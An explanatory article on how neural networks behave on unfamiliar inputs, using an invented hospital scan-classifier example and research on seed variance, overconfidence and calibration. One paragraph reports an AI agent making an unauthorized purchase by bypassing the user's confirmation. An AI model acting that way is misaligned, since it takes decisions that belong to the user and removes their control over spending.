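# Consistency and correctness of neural networks on unfamiliar inputs

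## What consistency, correctness and appropriateness mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, often millions or more. Training sets the parameters by fitting the function's outputs to a collection of examples, and people then use the network on new inputs. Some of these closely resemble the examples, while others come from a different camera, country or group of users. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution, or *unfamiliar*, when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A distribution here is the pattern of which inputs occur, how often, and with which answers.

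Three properties matter when deciding whether to rely on a network for unfamiliar inputs. *Consistency* means giving the same or an equivalent output when something that should not matter changes, such as the run (one execution of the system on an input), the random seed used in training, or the wording of a question. *Correctness* means that the output matches the truth, or matches a *label*, the answer that whoever scores the system takes as true. *Appropriateness* means that the output is an acceptable action given what is known at the time and what is at stake. Declining to answer or asking a person can be appropriate.

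We can check a neural network's consistency using only more of its outputs, but checking correctness requires an answer from outside the system. That answer is often missing for unfamiliar inputs, so it is tempting to infer correctness from consistency.

### A scan classifier at two hospitals

This example and its numbers are invented. Hospital A has trained a network on chest scans from its own scanner. The network classifies each scan as "pneumonia" or "clear" and gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with the two scores adding up to 1. Hospital B wants to use the network on scans from another manufacturer's scanner. B has 10,000 recent scans that no radiologist has labelled. It also has five retrained copies of the network from A, which A trained on the same data by the same procedure, each with a different random seed. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting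 values of the parameters and the order of the examples. B can run all five copies on all 10,000 scans and count how often they agree, but somebody has to read scans before B can count how often the copies are wrong.

Some real datasets have this structure. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses PadChest, a set of chest X-rays with 40% from one scanner and 60% from another, and EMBED, a set of mammograms from six scanners. Varying each scanner's share of the test set simulates a change of equipment.

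A single scan at B is enough to show each way in which the three properties come apart.

| | Outputs on the scan | Truth | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | all five copies: "pneumonia" | pneumonia | reports pneumonia |
| Consistent and wrong | all five copies: "pneumonia" | clear, but B's scanner adds a haze that resembles fluid | reports pneumonia |
| Varying and sometimes right | three "pneumonia", two "clear" | pneumonia | reports the output of whichever copy B installed |
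| Correct but inappropriate | "clear", with a score of 0.55 | clear | sends the patient home with no human reading |
| No answer, yet appropriate | three "pneumonia", two "clear" | unknown at the time | passes the scan to a radiologist |

A consistent right answer and a consistent wrong one look the same to B. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, present the same problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) discusses TruthfulQA, a set of test questions that illustrates how models can reproduce common human misconceptions. A model may repeat such an error on every run, so several methods that detect false statements by comparing a model's answers with each other can miss it.

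Variation is somewhat more informative. When there are only two classes, copies that disagree must include one that is right, but open-ended answers can differ and all be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. They also asked it how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3".

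*Wisdom of the Ensemble* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) already defines two terms for retrained copies of a model. *Consistency* is the model's ability to reproduce an output for the same input across several trainings, whether or not the output is right, and *correct-consistency* is its ability to reproduce a correct output. Accuracy alone does not determine either one, since two copies that are each right on 90% of scans may both be right on anywhere from 80% to 90% of them. The paper's motivating example is a car-safety system that detects a distracted driver one day and, after retraining overnight, misses the same driver the next. It rates a change from right to wrong as very severe for users' trust, and two wrong outputs in a row as less severe from the standpoint of consistency. That ranking suits a maintainer who worries about updates, but it is nearly backwards for hospital B,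 because a change at least draws attention to the scan and a repeated error does not.

A correct output can still be inappropriate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, made an unauthorized purchase, bypassing the user's confirmation. Even if the agent correctly chose the goods the user would have picked, buying them was inappropriate because the decision to spend the money belonged to the user. Similarly, B's system acts inappropriately when it sends a patient home on a score of 0.55, even though the scan happens to be clear, because a score so close to 0.5 doesn't justify treating the scan as clear.

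Declining to answer can be appropriate even though it is not a correct answer. The birthday prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, so "I don't know" would have been acceptable. A test that gives a point for each right answer and nothing for a blank would still have scored that reply the same as a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues point out that, under such scoring, a model that always guesses when unsure outperforms an otherwise similar model that admits uncertainty. They also note that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but is useless. Whether declining is appropriate therefore depends on the input and on what happens to the case afterwards.

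### Reliability and validity

Test theory, the branch of psychology and education that studies how to measure things like ability or attitude, has long made a similar distinction between reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the stability of a measurement under repetition, and *validity* is whether the instrument measures what it should. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is highly reliable, but the weight it shows is wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, treats systematic errors as a problem of validity and random errors, which make the same procedure give different results, as a problem of reliability. Averaging many weighings reduces the random error but not the systematic error of three kilograms.

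If the classifier is the instrument and pneumonia is what it is meant to measure, then consistency corresponds to reliability and correctness to validity. This also explains why consistency gets so much attention. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which draws on economists' surveys of how people value goods, observes that reliability is easy to test on a language model because one can sample the model repeatedly. A person asked the same question a thousand times cannot be expected to give independent answers.

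*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, states, "Reliability is necessary, but without construct validity it is empty." (A test has construct validity if it measures the underlying quality it is meant to measure.) The first half of that claim needs qualifying when applied to single outputs. Consistency is necessary for being right every time, because a system whose answers vary on a question with one right answer must sometimes be wrong, but an inconsistent system can still be right on a particular run.

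Validity can be partly checked without knowing the true answers. Economists use scope tests, which check whether people value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the same logic to AI models. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimated chance of winning by up to 69%, even though this has no bearing on the game. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong, though the check does not show which. A model that passes every such check may still be wrong throughout, just as the bathroom scale would correctly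 rank a heavy person above a light one while getting both weights wrong.

A third term from test theory, *measurement invariance*, fits the two hospitals even better. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes it as concerning whether a test functions the same way across models, languages, domains and deployment settings. Hospital A may have shown that its classifier is repeatable and accurate on A's scans. Invariance also requires that the same score mean the same thing at Hospital B, which A's results do not establish.

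Engineers use the word "reliability" more broadly than test theorists do. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing and divide reliability into consistency, robustness (stability when conditions change), predictability (whether the system's confidence indicates when it will fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). Readers therefore need to know which sense a writer means when calling an AI system "reliable".

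### Appropriateness as a social norm and as a decision

The fullest account of appropriateness in the AI literature, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), treats it as social. In this account, appropriateness guides individuals by prescribing and proscribing how they act, dress and speak, and communities construct it through approval and disapproval, which the paper calls sanctioning. Between strangers, it takes the form of norms. The paper defines a behaviour as normative when a widely shared and conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional when people keep it up because of the weight of precedent. The content of norms can therefore be quite arbitrary and change fast, and it depends on situation, role and culture.

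The paper uses three questions from the political scientists March and Olsen to describe how a person applies such norms: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? Its example is a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing, which run on the same language model. A joke that is fine in the comedy app is out of place in the support app, although the model has the same abilities in both. The paper adds that refusing too often can be just as problematic as saying something offensive, if users find the refusals inappropriate.

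In the narrower engineering sense, an output is appropriate if it is an acceptable action under uncertainty. Engineers judge this by probabilities and consequences, whereas the social account uses approval, so the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose radiologists at hospital B have gradually started letting scans with a score of 0.55 pass without a closer look, and nobody in the department or outside it disapproves. The practice would count as appropriate by the standard of Leibo and colleagues, but a safety engineer would object that it misses too many cases of pneumonia. This doesn't contradict Leibo and colleagues, who say that "appropriate" does not map neatly onto "morally good" and cite slavery as a practice that people once considered appropriate. But hospital B cannot use approval as its test, because it needs to find out whether its habits are safe.

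The engineering sense still depends partly on norms, because somebody has to decide how much worse a missed pneumonia is than an unnecessary second reading, and measuring the network can't settle that. Professional standards and law supply much of the answer. The social account also applies to unfamiliar situations. In one of its examples, from the philosopher Peter Railton, a traveller stranded in Dallas phones an old friend without a second thought. In Tokyo she would be much more reluctant to call a former exchange student she knew well, because she could not tell how he would take it. Her uncertainty about the norm is a reason for caution, as is the hospital's uncertainty about the scan.

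### Labels, confidence, calibration and AUROC

Correctness is measured against labels, which can be wrong. Suppose a radiologist labels 100 of B's scans and the classifier matches 88 of the labels, for a measured accuracy of 88%. If 5 of the labels are wrong, the classifier's true accuracy on these scans is between 83% and 93%. It is 83% if the classifier matched all 5 wrong labels and 93% if it matched none of them.

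*Confidence* is the probability that a system assigns to its own output. For the classifier, it is the higher of the two scores, so a scan with 0.8 for "pneumonia" and 0.2 for "clear" yields the output "pneumonia" with confidence 0.8. A language model can also write its confidence as a number in its answer. In either case, the confidence is itself an output and needs checking like any other.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its outputs that are correct. Among outputs with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by sorting outputs into bins by confidence, taking the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. A perfect score is zero. Suppose one bin has 60 scans with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 54 of the outputs are correct (0.90), while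 another has 40 scans with a mean confidence of 0.70, and 24 are correct (0.60). The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and their weighted average is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates correct outputs from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three correct outputs have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong output. The correct output has the higher confidence in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

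A system can do well on one of calibration and AUROC and badly on the other. A classifier that reports a confidence of 0.8 for every scan and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors, and its AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half. Moving all the confidences in the example above closer to 0.5 without changing their order would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

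### What makes an input unfamiliar

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of distribution shift. A shift occurs when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and answers Y at test time differs from the one in training. Because the definition is about whole distributions, some scans from hospital B may be indistinguishable from hospital A's even when there is a shift. The distribution can change in several ways.

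The most visible kind is a change of appearance. In textbook *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common causes in medicine. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses a separate term, *acquisition shift*, for changes of scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol, and reasons from a hidden variable Z, the patient's actual anatomy, which the scanner turns into an image. This description is more careful because it allows for P(Y | X) changing too. If a given shade of grey means fluid on A's scanner and healthy tissue on B's, the same image calls for different answers at the two hospitals. B would have to find out whether a new scanner changes only how scans look or also what they mean.

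New classes are a harder problem because the classifier has no correct output to give. A collapsed lung is neither "pneumonia" nor "clear", so five copies of a classifier with only those two classes would all be wrong, even if they fully agreed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions a new disease that appears during a pandemic, but treats it as a change in the patient population and therefore as covariate shift. For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, it matters more that the new disease is not on the list.

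Class frequencies, P(Y), can change while every image looks ordinary. This *prevalence shift* changes how often a given output is correct. Suppose the classifier outputs "pneumonia" for 90% of the patients who have it and for 10% of those who do not. At A, where 10% of patients have pneumonia, 1,000 scans produce 90 true positives and 90 false positives, so a "pneumonia" output is correct half the time. At B, where 30% have it, 1,000 scans produce 270 true positives and 70 false positives, so the same output is correct 79% of the time. Confidence scores for "pneumonia" outputs that were well calibrated at A would be too low at B, although the network and the look of the scans are the same.

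Finally, the relation between input and answer can change. If Hospital A records pneumonia based on the radiologist's impression, but Hospital B does so only after a laboratory test confirms it, identical scans can receive different labels. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this *annotation shift* and warns that correcting it may take tedious recalibration of labels or partial relabelling. The illness may also look different in the scans. *RadEdit* (2023) gives the examples of training data with more severe cases than doctors see in practice, and of a disease that occurs alongside different visible features, such as support devices. A real move between hospitals is likely to involve several of these changes at once.

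They are dangerous because training minimises the average loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between outputs and labels, over the training examples. These include every scan in A's archive and none from B. Many different parameter settings achieve a similarly low average. They must give much the same outputs on scans like A's, because different outputs would raise the loss. On other scans, different outputs do not affect the loss, so the output depends on the network's design, the seed and other details of the training procedure. Yu and colleagues note that minimising average loss works well when the training and test distributions match but may fail severely when they do not, and that no model can generalise to data that does not resemble its training data at all. Five copies that agree on A's scans can therefore disagree on B's. They can also agree on B's for a reason unrelated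 to pneumonia, such as a tendency of their shared training procedure.

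## What trained networks do where they had no training data

Several mechanisms determine whether retrained copies of a network scatter or agree on unfamiliar inputs.

### Many networks fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) traced much of the variation in how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs to *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on new examples from the training distribution. An arbitrary detail, such as the random seed, then determines which network it returns.

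One example from D'Amour and colleagues uses an epidemic model instead of a neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. This growth rate can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.3 per day. An infectious period of one day fits if β is 1.3, and a period of ten days fits if β is 0.4. In the standard epidemic model, infections then peak at about 3% of the population in the first case and about 40% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks, and the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

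In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones, so picking the copy that did best on ordinary images would not have helped much.

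The copies also classified ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. On average, two copies disagreed on 50.9% of these photos, compared with 24.5% of ordinary test images from the same classes. Yet their accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied, with a mean of 25.9% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

By the same figures, two copies often make the same mistake. They disagree on 50.9% of the photos, so they agree on 49.1%. Both can be right on at most about 25.9%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

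D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with BiT, a larger classifier pre-trained on a much bigger image collection. Its copies disagreed on 25.3% of the unfamiliar ObjectNet photos, more than twice the 9.4% for ordinary images from the same classes. Both rates were lower than the smaller classifier's, though part of the improvement may come from starting all BiT copies with the same pre-trained parameters.

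Their medical example is close to hospital B's situation. They made ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set. Results vary more in small samples, but a statistical test indicated that sample size was unlikely to explain the whole difference (p = 0.007).

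### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much wider spread on a language task. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned each one (trained it further) to decide whether one sentence implies another, using examples from a dataset called MNLI. The copies differed only in the starting values of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples.

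On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs they had designed to expose shortcuts. In one group, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, the copies scored between 0.0% and 66.2%, while guessing would score 50%.

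A likely explanation is that a network can do well on MNLI either by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second or by using word order. Ordinary examples seldom distinguish the two strategies, but the swapped sentences do. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many equally low points, so the starting values and the order of examples determine which one the network reaches.

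A later finding by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this picture. They compared the parameters of the 100 copies to see which lay in the same basin, a region of low loss where one network's parameters can be gradually changed into another's without the loss rising. The copies that did fairly well on the word-overlap sentences lay in one basin and those that failed lay in another. The copies that failed had therefore learned a different solution rather than a slightly worse version of the same one.

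However, the seed made little difference for some kinds of sentences. HANS also contains passive sentences, such as "the senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. No copy scored above 4% on these, and the average was 1%, so the 100 copies agreed almost perfectly on the wrong answer. Even on ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 copies missed the same 526 out of 9,815, although some of those examples are arguably mislabeled.

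Shared errors like these can have a cause that retraining does not remove. D'Amour and colleagues call a failure *structural* when the wrong solution fits the training data best. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict cancer in the training images, so a network that fitted those images as well as possible would use it, whatever its seed. If hospital A's staff had put a marker on the scans of their sickest patients, all five of B's copies might have learned to rely on it.

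### Is a lucky seed lucky twice?

Some differences between copies of a network come only from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates these from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test examples. The best 15% of seeds on one set of examples did just 0.09% better than average on another. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation was real. Larger models are therefore not always more consistent, at least when fine-tuning is unstable.

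Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, asked the same question about a stricter property than accuracy. A network has *certified robustness* on an input if a program can prove that changing each pixel by up to a chosen amount never changes the output. The proof guarantees consistency under these small changes, even if the output is wrong. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They stopped training at a fixed accuracy and tried to certify each network on 100 test images, allowing five minutes per proof.

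The ten networks trained on digits had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At one disturbance size, the program certified the networks as robust on 54.3% of images on average, but the standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

Le and Cao then divided the 100 images into two sets of 50 and checked whether networks that were highly robust on one set were also highly robust on the other. For the digits, the correlation was between 0.966 and 0.989, depending on the size of the disturbance. For Mars, it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. They conclude that users cannot count on getting a robust network by choosing the seed with the best certificate.

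The Mars result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because ten networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A measured value of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Both sets of 50 also came from the same test data, so the study did not test whether a seed that does well on those images also does well on unfamiliar ones. The digit result is more worrying for consistency, because the very high correlations mean that the seed produced lasting differences in robustness that did not show up in the networks' accuracy.

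### Straight lines far from the data

Underspecification explains why outputs can vary but not what they will be, which we can better predict by looking at how a network calculates them. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a number t, then outputs ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which is t if t is positive and zero otherwise.

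If the network has a single input x, the graph of one unit is a straight line with one bend. Adding units together and stacking them in layers produces more bends, but only a finite number. Beyond the last bend on either side, the graph of the whole network is straight.

Suppose x is the average brightness of a scan, all training scans have a brightness between 0 and 4, and the network calculates

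s(x) = −1 + max(0, x − 1) − 0.5 × max(0, x − 3).

Here s is the network's raw score for "pneumonia" minus its raw score for "clear". The standard *softmax* formula converts raw scores into confidences. With two classes, it gives "pneumonia" a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

At x = 2, s is 0 and the confidence is 0.5. At x = 4, the edge of the training data, s is 1.5 and the confidence is 0.82. The line has no bends beyond x = 3, and s grows by 0.5 for each unit of brightness. The confidence therefore reaches 0.989 at x = 10 and 0.9999 at x = 20, although no training scan was anywhere near that bright. On the dark side, the line happens to be flat below x = 1, so s stays at −1 and the confidence in "clear" stays at 0.73.

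Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network with many inputs becomes almost fully confident in one class when an input is scaled up far enough. The ReLU units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and in each region the raw scores are linear functions of the input. Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing factor moves it outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it, and because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one for good. From there on, each class's raw score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the score with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so the network's confidence in that class approaches 1.

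The proof assumes that the classes have different rates in that final region, though it allows for rare directions in which the two highest rates tie. The flat side of the example does not meet this condition. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine such a case in a normally trained network with many inputs, unless the network's output is constant.

The researchers also tested the effect by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence after training, does not solve the problem because the scores keep growing as the image is scaled up and eventually outweigh any constant.

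The theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues found that confidence was still high within that range, but it reached certainty only when they altered the images to raise it. Their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test photos, 0.800 on photos of house numbers, 0.738 on photos of classrooms, and 0.825 on noise. None of the unfamiliar images belonged to any of the ten classes, so every output for them was wrong.

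Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give all classes equal confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On house numbers it fell to 0.263, but on classrooms, which look more like the training photos than noise does, it was 0.745, slightly higher than before. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the network by adding an extra class, and proves that this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data.

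### Drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found almost the opposite behaviour. As images and texts became less like the training data, a network's outputs often drifted towards a single constant value. This value was close to the *optimal constant solution*, the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, that solution gives each class a confidence equal to its frequency in the training data, which would be 0.1 for each of ten equally common classes.

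They tested this on eight datasets, with changes ranging from added noise to sketches in place of photos. To measure how unfamiliar the new data were, they trained a separate, simple model to distinguish them from the training data. The more easily this model could distinguish the two, the closer the original network's outputs tended to be to the constant. The pattern held for image and text networks and for three loss functions.

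Kang and colleagues explain the drift by following an input through the network. Each layer multiplies its input numbers, called features, by a table of weights, then adds constants called biases. Training examples produce features that vary in relatively few directions, and training adapts the weights to those directions. An unfamiliar input tends to produce features that lie partly outside them, so multiplying by the weights gives smaller numbers, which shrink further in later layers. By the end, most of the output comes from the biases, which do not depend on the input. Kang and colleagues also calculated the output from the late layers' biases alone and found that it closely matched the optimal constant solution.

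The paper's mathematical proof covers only a simplified type of network, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot yet predict exactly when the drift will occur or how far it will go. The drift does not occur for adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered slightly to mislead the network.

The drift lowers confidence when the classes are equally common, but confidence could stay high at hospital B. In the earlier example, 10% of hospital A's patients had pneumonia, so the optimal constant solution is 0.1 for "pneumonia" and 0.9 for "clear". If the network found few of the features it had learned in images from B's scanner, all five copies would tend to output "clear" with a confidence near 0.9. Their agreement and high confidence would both come from the mix of patients at hospital A.

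Kang and colleagues show that a different training target can make the drift useful. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for declining. With ten equally common classes, a fixed guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, which is less than the 0 for declining, so a network that has drifted to the constant will decline. In their experiments, these networks declined more often as the images became less familiar. On unfamiliar images, they earned more reward than ordinary classifiers, which almost never declined.

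These rewards would not protect B's patients. When 90% of patients are clear, always answering "clear" earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, which is better than declining. The network would drift towards declining only if the penalty for a missed pneumonia were more than nine times the reward for a right answer. Whether the constant output is safe therefore depends on the class frequencies and on the rewards and penalties that the designers choose.

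### Which behaviour to expect

The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of leaving the training data. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by larger and larger factors. Even if the weights respond weakly to the input, a large enough factor will make that response outweigh the biases. Kang and colleagues mostly change what the input contains, and their proof assumes that the input's overall size stays within a limit.

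Hospital B should therefore worry about runaway confidence if input values can leave their normal range. This could happen if B's software passed pixel values between 0 and 4,095 to a network trained on values between 0 and 1. Drift towards a constant is more likely if the values are normal but the images contain few of the features that the network learned. The drift is often only partial. For example, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence was lower on photos from other datasets than on CIFAR-10 photos, but still far above 0.1.

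| What is unfamiliar about the input | Likely output | Likely agreement among retrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Values far outside the training range | Confidence near 1 | Uncertain: copies may be confident in different classes |
| Normal values, but few learned features | Close to the class frequencies in training | High |
| Learned features in new combinations | Depends on which features the copy uses | Low if several strategies fitted the training data |
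| A misleading feature that helped in training | Wrong, often with high confidence | High |

The experiments with retrained copies directly support the third row. The agreement in the other rows is inferred from how the networks work, although copies clearly share a misleading strategy on the passive sentences in HANS.

An input can also be of the same kind as the training examples but more extreme. Suppose a weather-forecasting network was trained only on records without strong tropical cyclones. Those records don't show how such a storm develops, so the network may forecast a much weaker one. Copies retrained with different random seeds would learn from the same records, so they might all underestimate the storm, and a forecaster who took their agreement as reassurance would be misled.

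### When independently trained networks must agree

A recent theory gives conditions under which copies cannot differ much. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, consider networks that output a number, and define the disagreement D between two of them as the average squared difference between their outputs. Their proof compares the two networks, f₁ and f₂, with a third that nobody needs to build, whose output is the average of theirs. If "error" means the average squared difference from the truth, then

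D = 2 × (error of f₁ + error of f₂ − 2 × error of the average).

For example, suppose the truth is 1 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0.8. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, and the average output of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The formula gives 2 × (0.16 + 0.04 − 0.18) = 0.04, which is the square of the difference between 0.6 and 0.8. The squared difference between two networks' outputs is therefore proportional to how much averaging the outputs reduces the error, compared with the mean of the networks' separate errors.

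Now suppose each network has n units. Placing them side by side and averaging their outputs makes a network with 2n units, so the average cannot have a lower error than the best network of that size. Let R(n) be the lowest error that any network with n units can achieve, and suppose f₁ and f₂ each come within ε of it. Then

D ≤ 4 × (R(n) − R(2n) + ε).

If doubling the size would barely reduce the error, two well-trained networks must give similar outputs. For example, if R(n) = 0.050, R(2n) = 0.048 and ε = 0.001, the disagreement is at most 4 × 0.003 = 0.012, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.11 between two scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

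The bound applies even to inaccurate networks. If networks of both sizes have high error because the inputs contain too little information, the bound still implies that they agree. Eaton and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain the surprisingly high agreement that other researchers have found among separately trained language models.

The condition on ε is hard to meet because each network must be close to the best possible one of its size. Practical training doesn't guarantee this, and the unstable fine-tuning of the larger BERT model suggests that some runs end up far from the best. The more serious limitation for hospital B is that all the averages are over the training distribution. The formula for D is arithmetic, so it also holds for B's scans, but nothing in A's training brings the copies close to the best possible error on those scans.

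The bound partly carries over if B has the same types of scans as A in different proportions. If no type of scan is more than five times as common at B as at A, the disagreement at B can be at most five times as large, or 0.06 in the example above. But if B's scanner adds a haze that never appeared at A, no such multiple exists, and the theory sets no limit on how much the copies may differ.

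## Choosing the unfamiliar inputs to test on and recognising them in use

How a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs depends on what makes them unfamiliar, so hospital B has to test the classifier on the changes it expects. Once the classifier is in use, the hospital also needs a way to notice scans unlike any it used in testing.

### Building a test set region by region

B can start by listing the ways its scans may differ from A's. Each difference defines a *region*, a group of inputs that share that difference, and each region needs its own test scans.

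| Expected change | Source of test scans | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| B's main scanner | Random sample of B's recent scans, with radiologists' labels | Missed pneumonias and false "pneumonia" outputs |
| Portable bedside machine | Random sample from B's wards, with labels | The same |
| Children | B's archive, with labels | The same |
| Blur from patients who move | A's labelled scans, after software has blurred them | The same |
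| Collapsed lung, a condition outside the two classes | B's confirmed cases | How often the system flags the scan instead of reporting a class |

Generated inputs such as the blurred scans are easy to make, and they keep their labels as long as the diagnosis stays visible. However, they cover only the changes that someone thought to simulate. Yu and colleagues caution that even for existing test collections, it is unclear whether shifts defined by chosen attributes or by the source of the data resemble real ones closely enough. The blurred scans also still follow A's labelling rule, so testing on them cannot reveal that B records pneumonia by a different standard.

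Researchers sometimes divide unfamiliar inputs into broader groups. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses three test sets for each familiar set of photographs: one of altered images, one of images from a related setting, and one of images from classes absent from training.

The test scans must play no part in training or tuning. If B tries ten contrast settings and keeps the one with the best test result, some of that result is luck. Yu and colleagues describe how DomainBed, a widely used collection of image tests, limits this problem. Researchers hold out one source or style of image at a time, train on the others, and are advised to choose settings using data from the training distribution.

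Programs that detect unfamiliar inputs need the same separation. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares detectors fitted on examples from the unfamiliar dataset they are tested on to detectors fitted only on other unfamiliar datasets, and finds that the first kind has inflated results. The inflation shrinks as the second kind is fitted on more datasets, and it was still shrinking when the benchmarks had no more datasets to add.

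### A good average with a failing region

Suppose B's radiologists label 1,000 scans from three of these regions, with the following illustrative results.

| Region | Scans | Correct outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, main scanner | 800 | 744 | 93% |
| Adults, portable machine | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Children | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| All | 1,000 | 886 | 88.6% |

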